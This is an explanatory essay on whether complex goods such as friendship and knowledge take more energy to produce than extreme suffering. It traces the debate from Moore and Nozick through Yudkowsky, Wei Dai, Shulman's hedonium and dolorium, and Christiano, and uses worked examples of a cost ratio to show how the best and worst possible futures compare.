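# Do complex goods cost more to produce than suffering? The argument and the replies

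## The question and the accounting behind it

Many people think the best things in life, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are complex, while the worst thing, extreme pain, is simple. If complex things take more energy to produce, a civilization that aimed at good would create less good per joule than a civilization that aimed at suffering would create harm. The worst achievable future would then be further below zero in value than the best is above it. That would give people who care about the far future a reason to put more of their effort into preventing the worst outcomes, even if they care equally about happiness and pain.

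Most people who debate this question are longtermists, who hold that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority. Some of them work on s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Many other longtermists assume a rough symmetry between the best and the worst futures, and often cite a 2012 blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expected pleasure and pain to take the same resources to produce. The argument from complexity, which its proponents set out between 2022 and 2024, is that this symmetry fails for anyone who thinks the good includes more than pleasure.

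### What makes a life go well

Whether good takes more resources to produce than bad depends on what counts as good. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, a division the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats as standard.

Hedonism, as Pummer (2017) defines it, is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself. Pleasure here includes the satisfaction of solving a problem as well as the taste of a good meal. On a desire or preference theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they never learn of it. An exile who wants her family to be safe is better off if they are safe, even if no letter reaches her. Pluralists think that several things are good in themselves. The usual form of pluralism is an objective list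 theory, whose list might include knowledge, achievement, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Its defenders hold that these things benefit people whether or not they want them. Pummer notes that most pluralists agree with hedonists that pleasure is good in itself and disagree only about whether anything else is.

Which theory is right hardly matters for most lives today. People tend to want the things on the pluralist's list and to enjoy them when they get them, so someone with close friends and absorbing work does well on every theory, while someone lonely and in chronic pain does badly on all of them. But desire, enjoyment and the goods on the list go together because of how human minds work, and a civilization that could design minds could make ones in which they don't.

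Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe what designers might do on each theory. For the hedonist they could build minds capable of bliss that no human brain can reach. For the preference theorist they could build minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some preference theorists refuse to count wants as odd as that one, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would be much of an obstacle, since a digital mind could want love and knowledge and find close analogues of both in virtual reality. (Frustration would be just as cheap: a mind that wants there to be fewer than fourteen stars costs no more to build, and it will never get its wish.)

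Objective goods are harder to mass-produce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers might identify the constituents of friendship, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and combine them more efficiently. Friendship may well then require fewer resources than it does for humans. But they compare it only with human friendship, while the question about the best and worst futures requires comparing it with suffering. A friendship that takes a thousandth of the resources of a human one could still take far more than a comparable amount of agony.

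### Value per joule

Value efficiency is the amount of good or bad that a use of resources yields per unit of those resources, such as a joule of energy or a unit of computation. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) explains why the most efficient use matters. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, then some arrangement of matter yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future consists of as many copies of it as the available resources allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open what that arrangement is. It might be a whole planet with a long history, or a short and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

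The sugar cube is close to what hedonists have in mind. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman's 2012 post with the names "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce the most pleasure, and "dolorium", for resources arranged to produce the most pain. "Utilitronium" sometimes refers more broadly to whatever a given theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value, so a pluralist's utilitronium might look more like the planet.

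The cost ratio, k, is the value efficiency of the most efficiently produced suffering divided by that of the most efficiently produced good. If k = 1, a unit of good takes the same resources to produce as a unit of bad, and if k = 10, it takes ten times as many. A hedonist and a pluralist can agree entirely about dolorium and still get different values of k, because they divide by the value efficiency of different goods.

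Most pluralists count pleasure as a good, so they must give hedonium some value, which limits how large k can be. Suppose that a joule can produce equal amounts of pleasure or pain, and that a pluralist gives hedonium a tenth of the value that a hedonist gives it. This pluralist can always choose to produce hedonium instead of friendship, so k cannot exceed 10, however much energy friendship takes. To get a very large k, a pluralist must also claim that pleasure on its own is worth almost nothing.

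The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, raises two cautions about efficiency. First, efficiency is a rate, which is different from intensity. The matter that yields the most pleasure per joule might yield an enormous number of faint pleasures. Second, efficiency in Shulman's sense leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware and software. Machines for producing pain might be easier to make, even if pleasure and pain take the same resources to run.

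### Fixing the unit

This arithmetic requires good and bad to share a unit. By convention, one unit of good is the amount that just makes up for one unit of bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this convention when they write that *g* units of goods and *b* units of bads add up to zero exactly when *g* equals *b*.

The convention is convenient, but it builds a moral judgment into the unit. Suppose two people agree that a machine can produce equally intense pleasure or pain for the same energy. One thinks that an hour of pleasure makes up for an hour of equally intense pain, and the other thinks that it takes ten hours. For the first person k is 1 and for the second it is 10, though they agree about the machine. So k can be high because goods take more resources to produce or because suffering weighs more, and the argument from complexity concerns only the resources. MacAskill, allowing for uncertainty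 between moral theories, estimates that bads should get about four to ten times the weight of goods, which is a claim about weight. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates quantity from weight by asking whether equal quantities of goods and bads contribute equally to the value of a life. That question makes sense only if there is some way to measure the quantities before weighing them.

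Knutsson doubts that there is a unit for comparing amounts of pleasure and pain. He imagines someone asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons", units of fear, or more "pridons", units of pride. Nobody could answer without knowing what one unit of each is, and he thinks units of pleasure and pain have much the same problem. One proposal in the academic literature is to use the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. Knutsson replies that it is unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone for optimized hardware, and that a machine built to produce many such differences might not seem to be suffering especially badly.

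Gambles between whole futures can give k a meaning without counting units of feeling. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. A future is then worth 0.3 to someone who is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a 30% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. The same method works for futures worse than extinction. Someone for whom k = 1 would be indifferent between certain extinction and an even chance of the best or the worst feasible future, while someone for whom k = 10 would need the best to be ten times as likely as the worst to accept the gamble. This seems a good answer to the objection that k is meaningless, but it does little to help anyone estimate k, since nobody knows what a galaxy of hedonium or dolorium would be like.

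### The identity, with an example

With a unit in place, the value of a future follows from how a civilization divides its resources, *R*:

Total value = *R* × (share spent on good × efficiency of good − share spent on bad × efficiency of bad)

The two shares need not add up to one, because much of what a civilization does may have no value in itself either way.

Suppose a civilization has 1,000 joules, and each joule can produce 2 units of either good or bad, so k = 1. 60% of the energy goes to good things, 10% to things that involve suffering, and 30% to upkeep. The total is 1,000 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 2) = 1,000 units. If all the energy had gone to good things, the total would have been 2,000, and if it had all gone to suffering, −2,000. The best and worst totals are equally far from zero, and the mixed future reaches half the best total.

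If k were 10 because good took ten times as much energy to produce, with suffering still at 2 units per joule, the worst future would stay at −2,000 and the best would be only 200. In general, the worst future is k times as far from zero as the best.

The identity assumes that twice the resources can do twice the good or twice the harm. Some moral theories limit how much good there can be, and under those theories the calculation gives a different result.

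### Range, probability and expected value

The cost ratio determines how far the worst feasible future lies below zero compared with how far the best lies above it. How the future is likely to go depends on other things, though people often infer it from the ratio.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which makes it partly a matter of probability. A worst future defined similarly, at the 0.01th percentile, might be far better than a universe of dolorium if hardly anyone ever wants to make dolorium. The argument from complexity requires a physical definition instead, in which the best and worst futures are the best and worst that a civilization could bring about with the resources it can reach.

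The likelihood of these futures depends on motives, institutions and luck. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to reduce s-risks, grants that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose k = 10, so that the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10, and that there is a 20% chance of the best, a 1% chance of the worst, and otherwise a future worth nothing. The expected value is 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1. If the chance of the worst rises to 3%, the expected value becomes −0.1, even though k is still 10.

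Someone can consistently accept a wide gap between the worst and best futures and still be an optimist. Even with a weight of four to ten on bads, MacAskill suspects that making good futures better generally deserves priority over reducing s-risks, because he expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bads, and because s-risks look hard to reduce. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay by Jacy Reese Anthis, treats the expected value of human survival as an open question and gives arguments that it is positive and arguments that it is negative.

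### Views with no common unit

Some people would reject the accounting whatever numbers went into it. Suffering-focused views give reducing suffering priority over creating goods. On some of these views, suffering weighs more, so it takes a great deal of good to make up for it. These views fit the identity, with a high k. On others, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, intense suffering has lexical priority, which means that no amount of good can make up for an increase in it. Someone who holds such a view would refuse the gamble between the best and the worst future at any odds, so k has no finite value for them.

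Minimalists go further and deny that there are any goods to weigh against the bads. Ajantaival, in *Minimalist Axiologies Series*, describes these as views on which one outcome is better than another only by containing less of what is bad. One example is tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk. On this view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be if the person has no craving to change it, and adding pleasure does not improve it. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023) points out that hedonist, preference and objective list theories usually assume that enough good can offset any bad. Magnus Vinding presses the same point against Shulman in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*. He thinks people need to argue that happiness can outweigh suffering at all before they ask whether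 pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce.

If minimalists are right, the efficiency of good is zero, and the best feasible future is worth no more than an empty universe. They already believe, on other grounds, that the worst futures matter more than the best, so they have no interest in how many resources it takes to produce hedonium. They still care how many it takes to produce dolorium, because that determines how much suffering a civilization could produce if it tried.

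## 1903 to 2009: the claim that the good is made of many things

The argument from complexity starts from the claim that the best things in life have many parts, and that simple pleasure is not one of them. Philosophers defended this claim for about a century before anyone drew conclusions about energy from it. An influential early defence is G. E. Moore's *The Ideal* (1903), the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. In the same chapter, Moore suggested that pain can be a great evil while being much simpler than any great good.

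### Moore's greatest goods

Moore's "method of isolation" tests whether something is good in itself by imagining a universe that contains only that thing and asking whether it is good that such a universe exists. He thought personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty pass this test far better than anything else. Both are states of consciousness, which he described as "highly complex organic unities".

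The enjoyment of beauty shows what Moore meant by a complex good. Someone listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has to hear the notes, grasp the melodic and harmonic relations between them, and feel an emotion that suits the music. Moore thought that neither the hearing nor the emotion would be worth much without the other. The experience is worth still more if the listener also believes, correctly, that the beautiful thing exists. Affection requires all of this, and the person who receives it must also be good, which for Moore mostly meant appreciating beauty and other people. So affection consists largely in appreciating someone else's appreciation.

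In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the book's first chapter, Moore defined an organic whole as one whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the value of such a whole as *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are the values of the parts on their own and *c* is the additional value of their combination. For example, awareness might be worth 1 by itself, a beautiful object that nobody sees might be worth 0, and awareness of the object might add 50. The parts are still worth 1 and 0 inside the whole, and the 50 belongs only to the combination.

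This gave Moore an answer to Henry Sidgwick, the leading hedonist of the previous generation. Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, and that pleasure must therefore be the only ultimate good. Moore replied that even if nothing is valuable unless it includes some pleasure, a whole that also includes affection could be worth far more than the pleasure in it.

Moore's list is shorter than that of most pluralists today. He gave no value to achievement in itself, and in *Principia Ethica* he gave little or none to knowledge except as part of larger goods. Some philosophers also reject the principle of organic unities, on which the list relies. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it through a long discussion of Schadenfreude, a supposed example of such a unity. Without organic unities, Moore cannot hold that parts with little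 value of their own combine into the greatest goods.

Even if the principle is right, good may still be efficient to produce. In the example above, awareness of a beautiful object is worth 51. If it takes ten times as much energy as a simple pleasure worth 1, it still yields about five times as much value per joule. Complexity makes good take more energy than bad per unit of value only if the energy a good requires grows faster than its value as parts are added, and organic unities are a reason to think that value can grow very fast.

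### Pain as the exception

Moore thought that most great evils, like great goods, are complex wholes. Cruelty, for instance, combines awareness of someone else's pain with enjoyment of it. He made a carefully worded exception for pain.

Moore considered the consciousness of pain evil, rather than pain itself, since a pain that nobody felt would do no harm. He thought that consciousness of intense pain could be a great evil by itself, without any emotion directed at it. But consciousness of intense pleasure did not seem to him a great good by itself, though it might have "some slight intrinsic value". He wrote that pain therefore "appears to be a far worse evil than pleasure is a good". He still counted the consciousness of pain as an organic unity, because it includes both the awareness and its object. But he thought it simpler than every great good and every other great evil, partly because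 its object may be "absolutely simple".

Moore hedged throughout the passage with words like "seems" and "appears", and in his summary of the chapter he wrote that pain is the only exception "if it be a great evil". He offered no argument beyond his own judgment on reflection. Most hedonists before him, including Sidgwick, had held that a pleasure is exactly as good as an equally intense pain is bad.

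Consciousness of pleasure is as simple as consciousness of pain, so a simple good exists on Moore's account, but he thought it was worth very little. Someone who agreed with everything he wrote about the complexity of affection, but who valued intense pleasure as much as they feared intense pain, would have no reason from Moore to think that k is above 1. On his view, k is high because simple pleasure has little value and because of whatever resources the complex goods take to produce.

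Moore also noticed that adding pleasure to a good whole, such as the enjoyment of a painting, improves it by much more than the pleasure is worth alone, whereas adding pain to an evil state of mind contributes only the pain's own badness. The combination of pain and evil may even be better as a whole, which was how he made sense of deserved punishment. So a little pleasure that takes few resources to produce might greatly improve complex goods, while pain does nothing comparable for complex evils.

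### Ross's list and McTaggart's oyster

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gave pluralism a more familiar form in *The Right and the Good*, where he held that four kinds of thing are good in themselves: pleasure, knowledge, virtue and justice. He defined virtue as acting, or being disposed to act, from good motives such as the desire to do one's duty, and justice as happiness in proportion to merit. He thought people know by intuition that these things are good.

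In the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross pointed out that hedonistic utilitarians have to show both that right acts are the ones that produce the most good and that pleasure is the only good. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Moore did. But Ross's own list of goods is only as strong as the intuitions behind it. If two worlds contain equal amounts of pleasure, but people keep their promises out of a sense of duty in one and out of fear in the other, anyone who prefers the first has some reason to count virtue as a good alongside pleasure. A hedonist can reply that people admire virtue because it usually makes others happy, and that they still admire it in an example where it adds no happiness.

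The list also includes pleasure, which is simple, and a pluralist who counts it as a good has to decide how much an enormous amount of it is worth. Kraut (2024) discusses a puzzle about this from J. M. E. McTaggart, a contemporary of Moore's, in which an oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for a very long time. Kraut uses the name "McTaggart's thesis" for the claim that the oyster will eventually, perhaps after thousands of years, have more well-being than the best human life of normal length.

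If the thesis is true, enough simple pleasure is worth more than friendship and knowledge. A civilization could then always produce hedonium instead, which limits how high k can go. A pluralist might reject the thesis and hold that no amount of mild pleasure is worth as much as a good human life. If they say the same about intense pleasure, the limit disappears, because no amount of hedonium can substitute for the complex goods. So pluralists who agree on the list of goods can disagree a great deal about the cost ratio.

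### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined that neuropsychologists could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You would float in a tank while thinking and feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences from a large library, and would come out every two years to choose more. If only pleasant experience is good in itself, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse, but Nozick thought we would. His first reason was that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

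The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes several studies in which most people who read the example seem reluctant to plug in. If their reluctance is reasonable, something matters besides how life feels from the inside, which counts against hedonism and every other theory on which well-being depends only on mental states. But their reluctance doesn't show what else matters or how much. Someone could refuse to plug in because they care a little about reality and still think pleasure makes up most of what is good in a life.

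The machine is also very different from hedonium. Its experiences are at least as rich as those of an ordinary life, and they include the feeling of friendship and of creative work. So a person could willingly plug in and still refuse to become a mind that feels one simple pleasure forever. To defend hedonium as the best use of resources, a hedonist has to defend becoming such a mind as well as plugging in.

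The standard hedonist reply is that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that their life so far had taken place inside a machine, and many chose to stay. He concluded that the usual reaction to Nozick's example should not be treated as evidence that people value contact with reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks that status quo bias is the best explanation.

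*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other factors that critics think could distort the answers, including doubts about whether the machine would work, unwillingness to give up responsibility for loved ones, and horror at Nozick's description. When Weijers tested the original version, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which has nothing to do with wanting contact with reality. Nozick's 1989 version avoids this problem because the choice lasts for the rest of one's life.

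De Brigard's respondents to the reversed scenario were all students, and some critics doubt that people answering a survey can think as they would if they really faced such a decision. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argues that the alternative scenarios also produce biased judgments, and describes experiments to find a relatively unbiased one. Even if the hedonists are right about the bias, their reply only removes some evidence against hedonism and gives no reason to believe that pleasure is the only good.

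Moore had an earlier example that seems to avoid the difficulty. He imagined a single person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists, and judged a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company are real. Status quo bias can't easily explain this judgment, because nobody in the example has to leave a familiar life or family. But this is the judgment of one philosopher who already rejected hedonism.

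The same example makes Moore's goods look less demanding than Nozick's. Moore thought that loving beautiful things and good people is "undoubtedly good" even when they are imaginary, though reality and true belief make it much better. A civilization that accepted his view could therefore produce great goods in virtual surroundings, without building the things its members enjoyed.

### Yudkowsky on why humans want many things

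Moore, Ross and Nozick all relied on intuitions about cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the online forum LessWrong, asked instead where human desires come from. His *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) begins with the fact that natural selection favours genes only by how many copies of themselves they leave. In principle, an animal could want only to leave copies of its genes. It would eat because it had worked out that it needed food to have descendants, it would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful, and it would see no point in sex with birth control.

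Humans aren't like this, and Yudkowsky explains why by the order in which learning and planning evolved. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. An animal could not foresee that eating fat now would help it live through the winter and breed in the spring, but it could learn to seek out food that tasted good. Similar rewards evolved for helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering important truths. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, since that took a much smaller change than rebuilding their motives around reproduction. Selection for reproduction alone had therefore produced many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". People still pursue these rewards for their own sake even when they no longer lead to descendants, as with chocolate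 or Bach on a CD.

Evolution seems a good explanation of why humans have many motives, but it is weaker evidence about what is good. It also explains why people are quick to anger and easily addicted, and few would count those tendencies as goods. Evolution should have left people with many aversions as well as many desires, so it gives no reason to think that the good is more complex than the bad.

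*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky, who was thinking mainly of artificial minds, considers what would happen if a powerful mind had nearly all human values but lacked one. Without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, the mind might find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that had all the feelings humans enjoy but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything would feel that it had made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when it had done neither. Yudkowsky describes such a mind as having become "its own experience machine". A mind that valued everything except experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he was unsure whether this was possible.

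Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. It needs to explore only until it has a good idea of which option is best, and most possible minds would then choose that option again and again. He sees wanting novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares losing one value to getting one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

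These examples suggest that combining values is more like multiplying them than adding them. Suppose a future scores 10 for pleasure, 10 for variety and 10 for contact with reality. Removing all the variety lowers its value from 30 to 20 if the scores are added, but from 1,000 to 0 if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky gives no formula, and he says that only some losses would be total. A pluralist who adds has to give hedonium credit for its pleasure, which limits k. A pluralist who multiplies can say that hedonium is worth nothing because it has no variety, and then k has no limit.

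Yudkowsky also gave the claim a more technical form in *Complexity of value*, an Arbital page that measures complexity by how much data an AI's preferences would have to contain for it to do the right thing with no further human guidance. The page applies this measure to a list of intrinsic goods by the philosopher William Frankena, and denies that the list could fit on one page of computer code. One objection is that people value things like freedom as means to happiness, so a mind that cared only about happiness would provide them anyway. Yudkowsky's answer is that such a mind would produce more happiness by creating huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. This explains why happiness and freedom are different goals, but a hedonist can accept the outcome.

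### Wei Dai's doubts

In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the site, questioned whether any of this shows that people with simple values are mistaken. He granted that the motives people display are complex. But he took a person's real values to be the ones they would endorse after enough reflection, and he thought much of the complexity could easily disappear during that reflection.

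Boredom was one of his examples. He felt it, but he saw no clear reason to turn the emotion into a preference, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. A future without boredom seemed unattractive to him, and he traced this reaction to a dislike of things that look too easy. He suspected that the dislike came from wanting to appear to be someone who likes a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that.

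Others in the discussion defended complexity. One argued that simple values are rare among all possible values, so expecting a brain full of detail to reduce to a simple rule is like expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai asked why all that detail should be relevant. Some of it surely isn't, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome. Another participant thought that desires for variety and for the safety of loved ones would probably survive reflection, because people who have them would want to keep them. The same participant pointed out that hedonism is less simple than it looks, since a hedonist has to specify what counts as a pleasure, how to count copies of the same mind, and how to compare infinite worlds.

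Dai concluded that defenders of complexity might have to settle for a weaker claim, that the plans of people with simple values would be bad by the defenders' own standards. That won't persuade a hedonist, but it is enough for the argument from complexity, because the argument is addressed to people who already think the good is complex, and k depends on what a person values.

Dai's other doubt, which is more awkward for pluralists, is that someone with complex values might still want a simple future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), he imagined an alien with all the usual human values plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, another name for hedonium. The alien would behave much like a human until it had the power to do this, and then it would make the universe very simple. Humans might be in a similar position, because a galaxy's resources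 may easily satisfy many of their values, and only a few may always require more. Those few would determine how people used nearly all their resources.

Suppose, for example, that friendship and knowledge need only a small part of the available resources, and that beyond this point only pleasure adds value. A pluralist with these values would use most of the universe for hedonium, and the energy required for friendship would have little effect on the total. Dai noted that this reasoning assumes that values add together. If they multiply, a civilization that had as much friendship as anyone could want would still have to preserve that friendship, because pleasure would be worth little without it.

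### What they did not say about energy

None of these authors claimed that complex goods take more energy to produce. Moore came closest to needing to address this, since he thought the purpose of all duty was to bring about as much affection and enjoyment of beauty as possible, which requires knowing what it takes to produce them. But he called a good complex when it has many parts that are essential to its value. Yudkowsky meant that human values take a lot of data to specify, which doesn't determine how much energy it takes to realize them. The futures he considered worthless lack good things because nobody in them wants such things enough to make them, and he never suggested that making them would take too many resources.

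## 2012 to 2022: the hedonist case for equal cost, and the objections

Carl Shulman posted *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, on 24 March 2012, and he expected the answer to be yes. His question did not cover goods such as friendship or knowledge, but if hedonism is true, pleasure is the only good a civilization has to produce. Equal efficiency would then defeat the argument from complexity.

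### What Shulman claimed

Shulman defined H as the number of hedons, or units of pleasure, produced per joule by the matter that produces pleasure most efficiently. He defined D as the number of dolors, or units of pain, produced per joule by the matter that produces pain most efficiently. He wrote, "By symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D," a sentence that Knutsson and the Center for Reducing Suffering both quote.

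Nobody has built either kind of matter, so this is an expectation about future engineering. The argument doesn't require H and D to be exactly equal. Suppose someone thinks a joule could produce either 10 hedons or 1 dolor, depending on how people use it, and thinks it equally likely that the numbers are reversed. This person is sure that H and D differ, but expects each to be 5.5 on average, so has no reason to expect the worst future to be further from zero than the best. To undermine Shulman's position, a critic needs a reason to think that D is likely to be larger than H, or that the gap would be wider if D were larger than if H were.

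H = D makes the cost ratio 1 only for a hedonist who thinks one hedon makes up for one dolor. If it takes *w* hedons to make up for a dolor, then for a hedonist k = *w* × D ÷ H. Shulman proposed distinguishing "traditional" hedonistic utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that such a trade wouldn't show whether a person thinks pain weighs more than pleasure or thinks dolorium is more efficient than hedonium.

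### Why human pain is stronger than human pleasure

Human experience seems to count against H = D. Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, notes in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) that most people would not accept some minutes of torture in return for as many minutes of any pleasure they know. It is hard to think of a pleasure that would make up for his opening example, the South African practice of "necklacing", in which a mob burned someone alive inside a tyre filled with petrol.

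Shulman explained the difference by natural selection. The worst thing that can happen to an animal is death, because it loses all the offspring it would still have had, while the best thing that can happen in a moment is a chance of one more pregnancy. If an animal could expect four more offspring, and a single mating gave it a one in ten chance of an extra one, it would lose forty times as many offspring by dying as it would gain on average by mating. Selection should therefore have made deadly injury hurt far more than mating pleases. An engineer designing a mind has no such reason to make its pains stronger than its pleasures, so Shulman saw nothing problematic in pleasures much more intense than any human has felt. Knutsson doesn't dispute that such minds are possible.

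This explanation shows that people would find their worst pains stronger than their best pleasures whether or not H = D, so the comparison is poor evidence against the thesis. The explanation does not show that H = D, and the case for the thesis still depends on the lack of a reason to expect a difference in either direction.

Magnus Vinding, in his reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, asks whether losses mattered more than gains for human ancestors, and largely accepts Shulman's view that they did. A man who won great power might have had so many children that his gain over an average man was larger than what an average man would lose by dying. Vinding doesn't find this wholly convincing, because having many children takes many separate matings, while a single death rules out all later ones, and the most prolific man would lose the most by dying.

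He is more doubtful that animals pursue mating for a pleasure that is positive in itself. They might instead act to relieve cravings that bother them. The fear of death could then be a much stronger craving than the desire for a mate, but satisfying either would only bring relief. As on tranquilism, there would be no positive experience to match the worst pain. Selection would still explain why pain is so strong, but it would give no reason to expect that engineers could build an equal and opposite pleasure.

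Vinding also points out that selection may not stop. If overwhelming pain helped animals survive, it might also help competing future beings, even if they have advanced technology. Their designers might give them maximal suffering because it motivates them best. Shulman's thesis is about the most pleasure or suffering that a joule can produce, so it could still be true in such a world. But it would offer little reassurance, since hardly anyone would be using energy to produce as much pleasure as possible.

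### Boredom as a safeguard

Evolution may also explain why people want more from a good life than pleasure. In *Hedonic asymmetries*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2020) begins by noting that very good outcomes seem much harder to create than very bad ones. People get bored, dislike the idea of joy without variety, and want their joys to be real and meaningful, but misery doesn't have to be varied or meaningful to count as bad.

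Christiano traces this to errors in an animal's rewards. Suppose an animal can choose between a hundred behaviours and repeats whichever feels best. If one harmless behaviour feels worse than it should, the animal avoids it and loses very little, because it has ninety-nine others. But if one useless behaviour feels better than it should, the animal does it over and over and neglects everything else. Even if errors of this second kind are very rare, one can be fatal. So selection favoured animals with general defences against easy pleasure, such as boredom and a distaste for pleasures that seem meaningless. Animals don't seek out easy pain, so they faced no comparable selection for defences against it.

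The argument works only if errors in an animal's rewards vary from one behaviour to another, because an animal whose rewards were all too high by the same amount would still choose the same things. Such variation seems very likely for animals in changing environments.

Christiano's explanation matters for the argument from complexity because Yudkowsky and Nozick appealed to boredom and the wish for real experiences in arguing against simple pleasure. If these are safeguards that kept our ancestors from wasting their time, they are weaker evidence that a universe of simple pleasure would lack something. Christiano thinks these safeguards make good worlds difficult, but not impossible, for humans to create. He allows that they might be unavoidable in any mind, in which case no outcome could be as good as the worst outcome is bad, but he thinks this is unlikely.

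Shulman has made a similar argument in online discussion. He grants that with present technology it is easier to raise someone's pain artificially than their pleasure, because animals seek shortcuts to pleasure and natural selection blocks the ones they find. For example, populations that have long had alcohol evolve resistance to it. But he thinks that with fine control over a nervous system, engineers could make pleasures that people would accept the most intense pains to get, second for second.

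### Why hedonists can do without friendship

Suppose that an evening with a friend takes 1,000 joules, including the energy that runs both people's bodies and memories, and gives them 10 hedons between them, while hedonium, the matter that produces pleasure most efficiently, yields one hedon per joule. A pluralist may think that the evening is worth far more than 10 hedons, because friendship is good in itself. A hedonist thinks that friendship is good only because it brings pleasure, so the same energy would do a hundred times as much good if it powered hedonium instead. On the hedonist's view, the best future therefore contains no friendships, discoveries or variety, unless one of these is part of the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

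In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined how an AI with hedonism as its goal might produce hedonium. To save resources, the AI would leave out any mental faculty not essential to feeling pleasure. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and do without memory or sense perception.

Anyone who wanted to produce suffering could save energy in the same way. Running a torture chamber takes energy, and so does maintaining the victim's memories of home. Dolorium would need neither. The best and worst futures would then each consist of one kind of bare experience, repeated as many times as the energy allows. If H = D and one hedon makes up for one dolor, k is 1. Some hedonists may doubt that a second identical copy of a pleasure adds anything, and they would need some variety in their hedonium, but by the same reasoning dolorium would need variety too.

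The hedonist can grant that friendship and knowledge are as complex, and take as much energy, as pluralists say. If hedonism is true, the argument from complexity still fails, because a civilization that stopped producing them to produce more pleasure would lose nothing of value. Pluralists who count pleasure as one good among several can accept part of this reply, and how much they can accept depends on how much they think pleasure is worth by itself.

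### What a unit of pleasure is

All of this assumes that hedons and dolors exist and can be counted. Knutsson challenges this by comparing pleasure and pain to fear and pride, which nobody could convert into comparable units. He worries that pleasure and pain may not come in quantities that anyone could add, subtract or compare per joule, however good the instruments. In that case, H = D has no clear meaning. Even if they do come in such quantities, the ratio may depend on which conception of pleasure and pain one adopts, and Knutsson warns that the conception on which H equals D might not be the one that matters morally.

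The best reply is that pleasure and pain are opposites, while fear and pride are not. Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This would explain why people can rank a headache, a dull afternoon and a good meal on one scale. Hedonists need a theory of this kind, but Justin Klocksiem's *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness* (2010) argues that several theories of pleasure have trouble explaining why pain is its opposite, especially those that treat the two as sensations or as features of sensations.

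Even if pleasure and pain lie on a single scale, H need not equal D. Temperature varies along a single scale, but it has a lowest possible value and no comparable upper limit, and heating something by ten degrees need not take the same energy as cooling it by ten. Dimensionalism answers the objection that H = D is meaningless, but it doesn't show that H = D is true.

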